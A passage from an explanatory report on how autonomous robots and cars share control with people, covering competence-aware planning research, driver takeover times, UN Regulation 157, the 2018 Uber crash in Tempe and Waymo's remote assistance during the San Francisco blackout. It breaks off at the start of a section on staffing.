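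| 3, unsupervised | The system acts with nobody involved | None |

An autonomy profile is a table of the levels the system may use for each action in each situation. For example, it might allow a delivery robot to drive along an empty path at any level, but to cross a busy road only at levels 0 and 1. Some entries reflect laws or technical limits and stay fixed. Others are provisional, and the system may ask to change them.

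A human feedback model holds what the system has learned about the person: the probability of each kind of feedback in each situation, how much effort the person has to make, and what tends to happen when the person takes control. The system does not know the feedback probabilities at the start, so it estimates them by recording each time the person approves, disapproves, overrides it or gives no feedback.

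The planner then combines these parts into a single decision problem. Like an ordinary planner, it chooses an action for each situation, but it also takes into account the level of autonomy just used and chooses the next one. The previous level matters because a person who has been supervising may react differently from one who has been reading, and because frequent switching is a burden. With four levels, the planner has four times as many states and four times as many actions to consider.

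The level also changes what the planner expects to happen. At level 2, for instance, the probability of reaching a new situation s′ is:

P(s′) = P(no override) × P(s′ if the system acts) + P(override) × P(s′ if the person takes control)

At level 1, an approved action has its usual effects, and a refused action leaves the system's state unchanged. The cost of each step combines the cost of the action, the cost of operating at the chosen level and the cost to the person, most simply as a weighted sum. The planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected total cost among those the autonomy profile allows.

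In a later simulation by the same group (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022, *Competence-Aware Systems*), asking for approval carries a penalty of 2 units, plus another 3 if the person refuses. Supervision carries a penalty of 1 unit, plus another 10 if the person overrides the machine. Suppose the person would refuse in advance exactly those actions they would otherwise override. Counting only these penalties, supervision has a lower average penalty than asking for approval if the person objects less than about one time in seven. If objections are more frequent, asking first is better.

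A system must try a new level of autonomy to learn how people respond to it. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error and usually makes some choices at random to discover better ones, but this would be reckless for a car. Basich and colleagues instead use gated exploration. The system picks a level next to one it already uses, favouring levels that it expects to incur small penalties, and if the profile forbids the chosen level, it must first get a person's permission. For example, a car may have learned that its driver almost never overrides it when it passes a parked lorry in daylight, with clear visibility and little traffic. It can then ask the driver to allow unsupervised passing under those conditions.

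If the initial profile allows only one level of autonomy for each action, the system may never find the best one. If it allows every level, learning takes longer and the system may act dangerously. Basich and colleagues recommend tight limits where failure would be serious, such as near pedestrians or at large junctions, and looser limits elsewhere.

They define the system's competence, for a given action and situation, as the level with the lowest expected cost if the system knew exactly how the person would respond. A system that uses this level everywhere is level-optimal. Their main theorem establishes that the system becomes level-optimal as the amount of feedback grows without limit, whatever it assumed about the person at the start. The theorem needs several conditions:

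- The person gives nearly the same feedback whenever the same situation recurs.
- The probabilities behind this feedback do not change over time, and depend only on the current situation, action and levels.
- The system keeps encountering every combination of situation and action.
- The person is willing to allow the best level, and a chain of permitted levels connects it to the initial profile.

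### Simulated robots and cars

Basich and colleagues tested the method in three simulated experiments, averaging the results over ten trials. In two of them, a robot delivered packages on a campus, where it had to cross roads and get through doors. The robot could not detect the poor visibility at some crossings. The doors were blue, green or red, but the meaning of the colours differed between buildings, so the robot had to learn from human feedback which doors it could open alone. At every obstacle, it started with permission to use only levels 0 and 1.

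When the robot repeated the same delivery, its use of the levels changed considerably. The table gives the percentage of actions at each level.

| Level | Start | Delivery 25 | Delivery 100 | Delivery 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: person acts | 12.5 | 25.0 | 18.2 | 12.5 |
| 1: approval first | 45.8 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2: supervised | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 3: alone | 41.7 | 12.5 | 81.8 | 87.5 |

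Autonomy did not rise steadily. At delivery 25, the robot did less alone than at the start, and half of its actions were supervised. By delivery 150, it either acted alone or left the action entirely to a person. Basich and colleagues attribute this to the costs in this task and do not expect it in every task.

The robot needed about 275 feedback signals to become level-optimal in almost all the situations it could still reach on its route. Across the whole campus, it stayed level-optimal in only about 90% of situations, because it had stopped visiting some of them. When the start and destination changed at random, it needed about 375 signals and 450 deliveries to become close to level-optimal everywhere. Most of the feedback came early, and all of it came from help the robot needed anyway.

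In the third experiment, a car had to pass an obstacle by driving into the oncoming lane. Before entering the lane, it could only ask for approval or hand over control. Once there, it was too late to stop and ask, so it had to drive under supervision or hand over. The car reached almost 90% level-optimality with fewer than 60 signals, and eventually performed the whole manoeuvre unsupervised. In the remaining 10% of situations, it had too little experience, if any, to learn the right level. These gaps matter more for a car than for a delivery robot, since rare situations on the road may also be the dangerous ones.

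The 2022 paper added a simulated car that chose its own routes through a map of Amherst, Massachusetts. As it learned, the car needed less help from people, partly because it began to avoid the town centre and other areas with many pedestrians, poor visibility or single-lane roads. Avoiding these areas may be sensible for a delivery, but it would not help a passenger who wants to get out in the town centre.

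Basich and colleagues also varied how consistent the simulated person was. The car reached level-optimality in all reachable situations even when the person gave the expected feedback only 80% of the time. It needed roughly twice as many signals as it did with a person who was 90% consistent. A person who started at 60% consistency and improved with each trip caused little delay. Modest inconsistency seems to slow learning rather than prevent it, at least when the errors are random. Real people's errors may not be random, since a tired supervisor tends to keep missing the same kinds of hazard.

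### What the learned competence measures

In these models, competence is a property of the machine and the person together, not just a measure of how well the machine drives. If a nervous supervisor overrides a car that would have driven safely, the car's competence is low by definition. Basich and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that a person who understands the system poorly can hold it back.

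A driver who trusts the car too much is more worrying, because they will rarely override it and will readily grant permission for more autonomy. The system records the lack of overrides as evidence that supervision is unnecessary, even if the driver didn't override the car because they were looking at a phone. A competence-aware car that learned only from a driver like George McGee, in the Benavides case, could therefore start doing more alone.

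There is still a good argument for relying on human permission, because people can know about dangers that a robot cannot perceive. A person may know that there is black ice on the pavement when the robot's sensors do not show it, and the robot can follow the resulting limit without understanding the reason. Other researchers have defined competence by the machine's own performance, for example by training a robot to predict the kinds of failure it is likely to have, but a robot cannot predict a failure whose cause it cannot perceive. Basich and colleagues also wanted to avoid setting an arbitrary score above which a machine counts as competent. The two approaches could be combined, so that a car would need both a low predicted failure rate and a person's permission before acting alone.

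The theorem describes what happens after unlimited experience. It does not limit how much harm the system causes while it learns, so it would hold even for a car that crashed many times along the way. The 2022 paper also proves a guarantee, called level-safety, that holds throughout learning. If the initial profile contains only levels that the person would allow, gated exploration never adds a level that the person would not allow. This guarantee cannot prevent an accident that the person failed to foresee.

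In that paper's version of the passing task, the car needed slightly more than 100 feedback signals to become level-optimal in all reachable situations, and all of them were overrides. These overrides were simulated, but on a real road each one would mean that a driver had to take control from a car that was trying to pass an obstacle. The model also leaves out the transfer of control and treats the override as if it worked at once. Wray and colleagues modelled this transfer, so a more realistic planner would need both methods. Deciding how many uneventful trips should persuade a person to grant permission is a separate, statistical question.

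### Missing information and changing operators

A robot may also misread consistent feedback. Suppose a robot can open doors by pushing but not by pulling, and its software does not distinguish push doors from pull doors. If a person correctly approves only the push doors, the answers will look random to the robot. It will still converge, but to a low level of autonomy at every door. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) points out that the convergence result does not show that the system reaches a good level of competence.

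Their remedy treats apparently random feedback as a sign that the planner may be missing information. If the system cannot predict a person's feedback in some situation with enough confidence, it searches for an explanation in sensor data that its planner does not yet use. For example, a robot at closed doors may receive approval half the time and disapproval half the time. Once it takes the size of the door into account, it may find that the person always approves light doors and always refuses heavy ones. The system tests the new feature on data it has set aside and adds it to the planner if predictions improve, which requires no extra work from the person.

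Data from a real car suggests the problem is common. Basich and colleagues analysed when two safety drivers overrode a prototype by braking or accelerating, and found that the two reacted to different things. One feature's correlation with a certain type of override was −0.17 for one driver and −0.55 for the other. Most correlations were weaker, so the features experts had chosen for the planner explained only part of the drivers' behaviour. Two drivers are too few to show how much people differ in general, but they do show that one driver's feedback may be a poor guide to another's.

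The 2022 paper tested the remedy with simulated people who had different habits, including a cautious one who took over in bad weather and a conscientious one who took over when the car was holding up traffic. After fewer than 50 signals in the passing task, the improved system used the right level of autonomy in all or nearly all the situations it met. Without the remedy, the car learned to hand over control in many situations it could have managed.

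But a system can get better at predicting a person without getting better at driving. Basich and colleagues describe a driver who feels pressure from the cars behind and overrides the system while it is safely waiting for oncoming traffic. A system that learns about the cars behind will predict this override correctly, and may then hand over control just when the driver is likely to act rashly. The method assumes that the person understands the system well enough to prevent actions it cannot perform. It can also use only features that the sensors can detect, so it would not discover black ice.

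Another weakness of the original model is that it treats everyone who helps the machine as a single, unchanging person. In *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness*, Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein (2023) extended it to several operators whose skill, fatigue and workload can vary. They have in mind a fleet of delivery vehicles that share a small team of remote staff and may have to queue for help. The planner tracks each operator's state and shared conditions such as weather or network quality. It can predict how these will change and time its requests accordingly.

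Mahmud and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that can reach a destination worth 100 points by crossing ice or one worth 10 points by a safe route. An expert operator can steer it across the ice, but an apprentice would probably steer it into the water. Each is on duty half the time. The original model treats them as one operator who succeeds about half the time, so the robot always takes the safe route. With the extended model, the robot crosses the ice when the expert is on duty, and the expert steers only on the icy part.

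The extended model provably converges under the same kind of conditions as the original, but it assumes that the system can observe each operator's state. A company can easily record who is on duty and how many requests are waiting, but measuring whether someone is tired or distracted is much harder. If the system mistakes an apprentice for an expert, it will do worse than the more cautious original model.

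All the competence-aware planners also assume that the machine can identify its situation correctly. Basich and colleagues explain that they cannot yet apply the method to a machine that is uncertain about its location or surroundings, because it could not determine which situation a person's feedback referred to. For example, an autonomy profile with strict limits at close range might not have stopped DART, because the spacecraft's software would have looked up the limits for the wrong distance.

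## Can a driver take over safely?

Wray and colleagues' route planner assigned a known chance of success to each attempted transfer of control. Researchers have tried to measure how drivers respond, mostly by having volunteers ride in a simulated self-driving car and then asking them to take the wheel. Most drivers react within a few seconds. It is harder to establish how long the slowest drivers take, and whether the quick ones understand the surrounding traffic when they start to drive.

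### From the alert to stable driving

Suppose a driver is reading on a phone while a Level 3 feature drives along a motorway. The lane markings disappear, and the feature issues a transition demand with a chime and a dashboard message. The driver has to notice the alert, look up at the road, put down the phone, and move their hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals. They also have to work out where the other vehicles are and why the alert sounded, and choose whether to brake, steer or hold the lane. Even after that first action, they may take a while to drive steadily.

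These steps overlap, so a driver can reach the wheel while still looking for the problem. Most experiments measure only the time until the driver's first action. According to Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, many researchers count a takeover as soon as the driver has turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal to 10% of its range. A driver can do either without knowing whether there is a car in the next lane.

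Someone who has been driving for half an hour knows what the surrounding traffic is doing, for example that a lorry has been gaining on them for the last minute. A driver who has been reading doesn't, which researchers call being "out of the loop". One glance through the windscreen isn't enough to catch up, because judging another vehicle's speed takes more than a moment and some of the relevant vehicles are behind.

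A very fast takeover can be a bad sign. In several experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, drivers with little time or a heavy mental load responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Drivers with more time tended to check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before taking over. An earlier review of eleven studies linked longer notice to slower takeovers and better driving afterwards.

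### How long takeovers take

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 experiments, which had 4,556 participants in total. The experiments yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

Because the experiments differed in many ways at once, the team also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment. The table shows how much each change lengthened or shortened the average takeover time. Rows marked with an asterisk are based on five or fewer studies.

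| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the car reaches its limit | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Driver holds a device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Driver's eyes are closed beforehand* | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Other traffic is present* | 0.49 seconds longer |
| Driver does a visual task with hands free | 0.29 seconds longer |
| Car issues a transition demand instead of none | 0.58 seconds shorter |
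| Driver takes over for the second time | 1.00 second shorter |
| Alert uses sound instead of only a visual signal* | 1.41 seconds shorter |

Holding a phone delays a driver much more than looking at a fixed screen does. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend against using handheld devices where an urgent takeover is possible, and suggest a mounted or head-up display as safer. Age had no consistent effect, even in experiments that compared people aged around 20 and around 70. Older drivers may make up for slower reactions by being more cautious.

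Practice makes the averages look better than they should. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people went through more than one condition, so many of the recorded takeovers were not their first. A driver on a real road may go months without an unexpected transition demand, so the next one is closer to a first attempt.

Drivers took over in 2.25 seconds on average in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference largely to motivation, since people with time to spare do not hurry. The overall average of 2.72 seconds therefore partly reflects how much time the experimenters gave drivers.

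Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied takeovers without time pressure, such as a planned motorway exit. Twenty-six drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system until it prompted them to take over. Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* reports that they drove in a simulator at 70 miles per hour and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. A car at that speed travels about 60 to 800 metres in that time. Drivers who were reading took longer, and their times varied more.

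The person who took 25.7 seconds had no reason to rush and might have been much faster in an emergency. The variation in takeover times still matters, because planned exits are far more common than emergencies and the car must keep driving until the slowest driver is ready. According to University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the researchers want designers to plan for the whole range of drivers, not just the average.

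The averages describe the slowest drivers worst. They leave out participants who did not react at all. Only five of the 129 experiments took place in a real car, and volunteers in a simulator may feel less danger and so less need to hurry. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer average also had a wider spread (a correlation of 0.82), so the average gives some indication of how slow the slowest drivers will be. But they warn that their data cannot establish how much notice is safe, because a crash may depend on a very rare case, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. Such cases will occur regularly in a large fleet.

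### The sequence in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the main international rules for Level 3 features. It came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. It covers roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version allowed speeds of up to 60 kilometres per hour, and the limit is now 130.

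The regulation prescribes what happens when the feature can no longer continue:

1. The car issues a transition demand. The reason may be a planned event, such as the motorway exit, or an unplanned one, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings.
2. The car immediately switches off any built-in display that the driver was using for something other than driving. It continues to drive, and it also controls the lights, wipers and demisting so that the driver can see out.
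3. The driver takes over.
4. If the driver has not taken over, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally ends in a stop. It must wait at least 10 seconds from the start of the demand, unless the car or the driving system has a severe failure.

Switching off the built-in screen removes one distraction, but a phone in the driver's hand stays on, and the experiments suggest that handheld devices delay drivers more.

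A car at 30 metres per second, or 108 kilometres per hour, covers 300 metres in 10 seconds. During the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, it covers 82 metres before the driver acts. At the regulation's top speed, a car covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds.

A car often cannot detect an obstacle ten seconds ahead. For example, the longest-range radar on the Uber test car in the 2018 Tempe crash reached 180 metres, which is 6 seconds of travel at 30 metres per second. Ten seconds of notice is therefore realistic for an exit on the map or for gradually worsening rain, but not for a load that has just fallen from a lorry.

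In a sudden emergency, the car has to act alone. The regulation defines an imminent collision risk as one that the car cannot avoid by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared, and provides for an emergency manoeuvre when such a risk arises. Stopping from 30 metres per second at that rate takes 6 seconds and 90 metres, and the car would travel nearly all of that distance before an average driver touched a control.

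When the car can give notice, 10 seconds is probably enough for most drivers who are awake to regain control. Zhang and colleagues summarise two earlier reviews on this question. One considered less than 7 seconds too little for a fully distracted driver. The other judged 10 seconds adequate, but added that the driver's state and the situation both matter. No waiting time is long enough for a driver who has fainted, so the regulation relies on the automatic manoeuvre. The regulation therefore requires more of the car than SAE International does at Level 3.

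### Why supervising is harder than it sounds

A driver using a Level 2 feature cannot count on 10 seconds' warning, or any warning, and has to notice the feature's mistakes without help. The United Nations treats these features as driver assistance and regulates them separately, under UN Regulation 171.

In the experiments, drivers at Level 2 took over in 2.14 seconds on average, compared with 2.80 seconds for those at Level 3 and above. The Level 2 drivers were already supposed to be watching the road and were less likely to have another task. Their advantage depends on actually supervising, which volunteers under observation are more likely to do than commuters on a familiar road.

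The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, has little confidence that drivers will take over safely. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) concludes from decades of research that people are very poor at monitoring an automated system for failures. They tend to pay too little attention to a machine that rarely fails, a problem known as automation complacency. Researchers have observed it in air traffic control and in simulated industrial plants, and the NTSB found it in the grounding of a passenger ship. Making a machine more reliable can therefore make people worse at supervising it. For example, a Level 2 feature that works well for months may be harder to supervise than one that makes a mistake every day.

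### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. Uber intended the system to drive mapped routes without human help, which would make it Level 4, but it was unfinished and still needed a safety driver. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver that evening, had a task much like that of a driver using a Level 2 feature.

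The road was dry and the street lights were on. Herzberg was crossing about 115 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was roughly 107 metres away, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software recorded | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
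| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
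| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path; held back braking for 1 second |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

Each time the software reclassified the object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that the object had been moving steadily across the road. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane. It did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, even though Uber trained its operators to expect such crossings and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

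When the software recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, its design prevented it from braking hard. Uber had added a one-second delay, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and the operator could take over, but no alert told the operator that the delay had begun. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, without braking fully to reduce the force of the impact.

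By a rough calculation, the car would have struck Herzberg at about 18 miles per hour instead of 39 if it had braked at 7 metres per second squared, the system's upper limit, from the moment it recognised the danger. This assumes that the brakes reached full force at once. The software also limited how quickly braking force could increase, so removing the one-second delay alone would have helped much less. Uber later raised the limit on that rate of increase fourfold.

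The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies, and the brake unit could not choose between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car's own warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and its automatic braking would have avoided the collision in 17 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in a separate test on a closed track, the standard car also avoided a dummy or slowed substantially.

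Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone throughout the drive. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she looked down 34% of the time towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. On the first lap of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on this same stretch of road. She looked down again 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

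The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and react. The car left a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. Those 1.9 seconds are slightly less than the average takeover time in the Level 2 experiments, but Uber told its operators to keep their hands and a foot hovering over the controls, which should have made them faster. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or at least reduced the impact.

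Earlier in the same drive, the system had alerted Vasquez that it was about to disengage, and she took control 3 seconds later. One quick response proves little about a driver's abilities, but her taking over when she had an alert and some time fits the pattern in the experiments. In the crash, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The shortest average takeover time in any of the 129 experiments was 0.69 seconds.

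Uber had also weakened human supervision. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber gave both jobs to one person after it introduced a simpler tablet, which let it run more cars. An inward-facing camera recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video unless someone reported a violation. Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in the preceding months and dismissed nine of them. Vasquez was not among the 18, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her recordings before the crash.

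The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, 2023).

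Blaming the operator first is defensible, because streaming a show is a deliberate choice rather than an ordinary lapse of attention. But Uber's design relied on every operator staying alert for hours beside a system that usually drove well, and research had long suggested that some would not. The company had also removed or weakened several protections that could have compensated for inattention, each for a reason that seemed sensible on its own.

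When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to 4 hours per shift. It kept Volvo's emergency braking active and ended action suppression. The revised software also kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software identified Herzberg at 88 metres and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact.

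### What a camera can tell about a driver

Uber also installed a camera system to monitor operators. If an operator looked away from the road for several seconds, the system immediately alerted them and sent a report to a supervisor. In July 2026 the European Union began requiring a camera that monitors the driver's face, according to *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars* (Popa, 2026).

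Such a system would very probably have caught Vasquez, who looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. It is less useful when a driver faces the road but is thinking about something else, because a camera measures only where the eyes point. A driver might also learn to look up just often enough to avoid the warning.

At Level 3, monitoring has a different purpose because the driver is allowed to look away. The car needs to check whether the driver is awake, in the seat and able to respond. This is easier to determine than whether the driver is paying attention, but it can change during a transition demand, for example if the driver dozes off.

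### Should carmakers skip Level 3?

People are bad at spotting a rare failure after an hour of boredom. Level 3 drivers don't have to, because they may look away until the car issues a transition demand. The manufacturer has to build a car that handles everything until the driver takes over, including sudden emergencies. It is also liable while the feature is driving, which gives it a reason to be cautious about where it allows the feature to be used.

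The main objection is that the driver is still the backup, but is less prepared to take over than someone who has been watching the road. If the car can stop safely whenever the driver fails to respond, it arguably doesn't need a driver inside its domain and could qualify as Level 4. Otherwise, it depends on even the slowest drivers to respond in time, and the experiments reveal least about them. Developers who skip Level 3 avoid urgent takeovers, but their cars have to handle every situation in the domain without a driver. Until they can, the test cars need supervisors like Vasquez.

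The carmakers withdrawing from Level 3 give mostly commercial reasons. In April 2026 S&P Global, a market-analysis company, reported that BMW was dropping its Level 3 feature from the revised 7 Series and that Mercedes-Benz would probably do the same with its S-Class and EQS. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable. Stellantis shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025, citing high cost, complicated validation and limited consumer interest.

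These features cost €6,000 to €7,000. Until recently they worked only in good weather, at up to 60 kilometres per hour, on approved German motorways, and they often switched themselves off. Few countries have written the UN rules into national law. S&P Global concludes that the first Level 3 systems worked technically but could not pay for themselves. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence about whether drivers can take over safely. Some of the restrictions that put buyers off also protect them. At 60 kilometres per hour, a car covers 167 metres in 10 seconds and stops in a much shorter distance than at 130.

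Both German companies are turning to advanced Level 2 features, which offer many of the same conveniences with cheaper equipment but leave the driver responsible. BMW's version allows hands-free motorway driving at up to 130 kilometres per hour and changes lanes when the driver confirms with a glance. S&P Global expects such features to spread much faster than Level 3 between 2026 and 2030. The change is questionable for safety because drivers will have to supervise constantly, even though the cars will drive well enough to make supervision dull. Much will depend on how well the cameras detect inattention.

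A draft Chinese traffic law would make the carmaker responsible for violations and crashes while a Level 3 feature is active (Huang, 2026, *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*). Courts would still have to decide who is responsible during the seconds when a driver has touched the wheel but does not yet understand the situation. For now, China prohibits hands-free driving with both advanced Level 2 and Level 3 features, according to S&P Global.

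The United States never formally prohibited hands-free driving, and Ford, General Motors and Rivian are extending hands-free Level 2 features to more models. Some North American carmakers still plan to offer Level 3. The country's road-safety regulator is also considering cars in which nobody could take over. In July 2026 its head, Jonathan Morrison, questioned whether driverless cars should still need manual controls, Popa reports.

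Current evidence best supports Level 3 in slow motorway traffic, where the car can give the driver long notice and stop safely if nobody responds. The case for it is weakest at high speed on roads without a shoulder, where a late takeover and an automatic stop are both dangerous. Advanced Level 2 features already operate at those speeds without guaranteeing the driver any notice before a takeover.

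## Can remote staff help driverless cars safely?

A Level 4 robotaxi has no driver to alert when its software cannot determine what to do, so it sends a question to a remote employee. In February 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 70 of these employees on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control*. Such help can fail because the answer comes too late or is wrong, and both happened at Waymo within a month.

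### Confirming a fact, suggesting a path and driving

In the simplest case, a remote employee confirms a fact. The car sends a question, such as whether a traffic light is out, and the employee picks an answer. Blaze Media's *Waymo denies overseas 'response agents' secretly operate its driverless taxis* (2026) reports that a Waymo spokesperson described the job as mostly answering multiple-choice questions.

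Waymo's remote agents may also pick a lane or propose a route for the car to consider, according to a document on the Oregon Legislature's website. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, an agent called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, the NTSB reports.

In remote driving, an employee steers, brakes and accelerates the car in real time. Tesla's staff can do this at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Two Chinese companies, Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide, also use remote driving, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes.

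| Form of help | What the car still decides | Effect of signal delay |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming a fact | Whether, when and how to move | Small, unless the fact can change within seconds |
| Suggesting a path | Whether the path is safe, and all steering and braking | Moderate, because traffic may block the path before the car uses it |
| Remote driving | Little or nothing while the person drives | Severe, because every command responds to an old picture |

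Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff abroad. A remote driver with the shorter delay would see the road as it was 150 milliseconds ago, and a command to brake would take about another 150 milliseconds to reach the car. At 25 miles per hour, the car travels 3.4 metres during the two delays combined, plus the distance it covers while the person reacts. At Tesla's limit of 10 miles per hour, it travels 1.3 metres during the same delays. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

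A delay of this size hardly matters for most questions, because the person needs several seconds to look and answer. A traffic light without power is likely to stay dark for a while, so an answer about it will probably still be correct when it arrives. But a school bus can extend or fold its stop arms at any moment, so an answer about them may be out of date.

Waymo says its cars can use or reject advice from remote staff. According to Changing Lanes, if the advice does not match the car's own data, the software can request clarification or refuse the advice and stay in a safe state. Remote staff have more authority over stopping, as California now requires that they be able to immobilise a car in its current path.

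Waymo's agents respond when a car requests help rather than watching the cars continuously, so they cannot replace a safety driver. If a car's software misinterprets a scene with high confidence, the car never sends a request.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it can cross, and waits for a reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

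Waymo (2026) later gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Some traffic lights had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above normal, agents took longer to answer, and some cars waited at dark junctions. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and hurried to park its cars or call them back to the depot. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

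Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of these ended when the car drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The fleet also crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions successfully that day. These figures fit Waymo's explanation that its cars could mostly handle the junctions but were waiting for answers.

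Even so, at least three stopped cars directly hindered emergency crews, according to the county transportation authority's (SFCTA's) summary of a city hearing on 2 March 2026. Stopped cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times, and in at least two of these cases first responders removed the car themselves.

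The city also had trouble reaching the company. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that Mary Ellen Carroll, director of San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, said dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One call was on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo blamed the slow answers on the same surge in requests, so the overload also delayed calls about the problems it caused.

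Mayor Daniel Lurie resorted to texting Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana. At 5:46 pm, nine minutes before the suspension, he wrote that a car was blocking a fire truck on its way to an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Mawakana replied at 8:24 pm that all the locations he had reported were clear.

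The city and the company disagree about when the trouble began. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Carroll told the hearing it started almost immediately, whereas Waymo says it began in the evening. Waymo's staff apologised for communicating poorly with the city. They said they had not stopped the service sooner because they wanted riders to reach their destinations, and PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

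Waymo was slow to disclose the scale of the problem. At a conference with the state commission in January, its representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which cars had obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company treated the number of stops as confidential until releasing it three weeks later. At the March hearing, it still declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, which would measure the harm better than the number of stops.

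Waymo's main remedy was to let the cars decide more by themselves. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, and cars there send fewer requests about traffic lights that are out. It also added an internal alert for sudden increases in such requests. In effect, Waymo changed an entry in the cars' autonomy profile, so that they need a person's approval less often to cross a dark junction during a known blackout.

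The change makes sense under the ask-or-act calculation, because asking had led to long waits. But the checks presumably prevented some mistakes. Waymo's account doesn't include how often an agent told a car not to cross, so outsiders can't judge how much safety the company gave up. An error in the regional marking would also affect many cars at once.

### Why average demand is a poor guide to staffing

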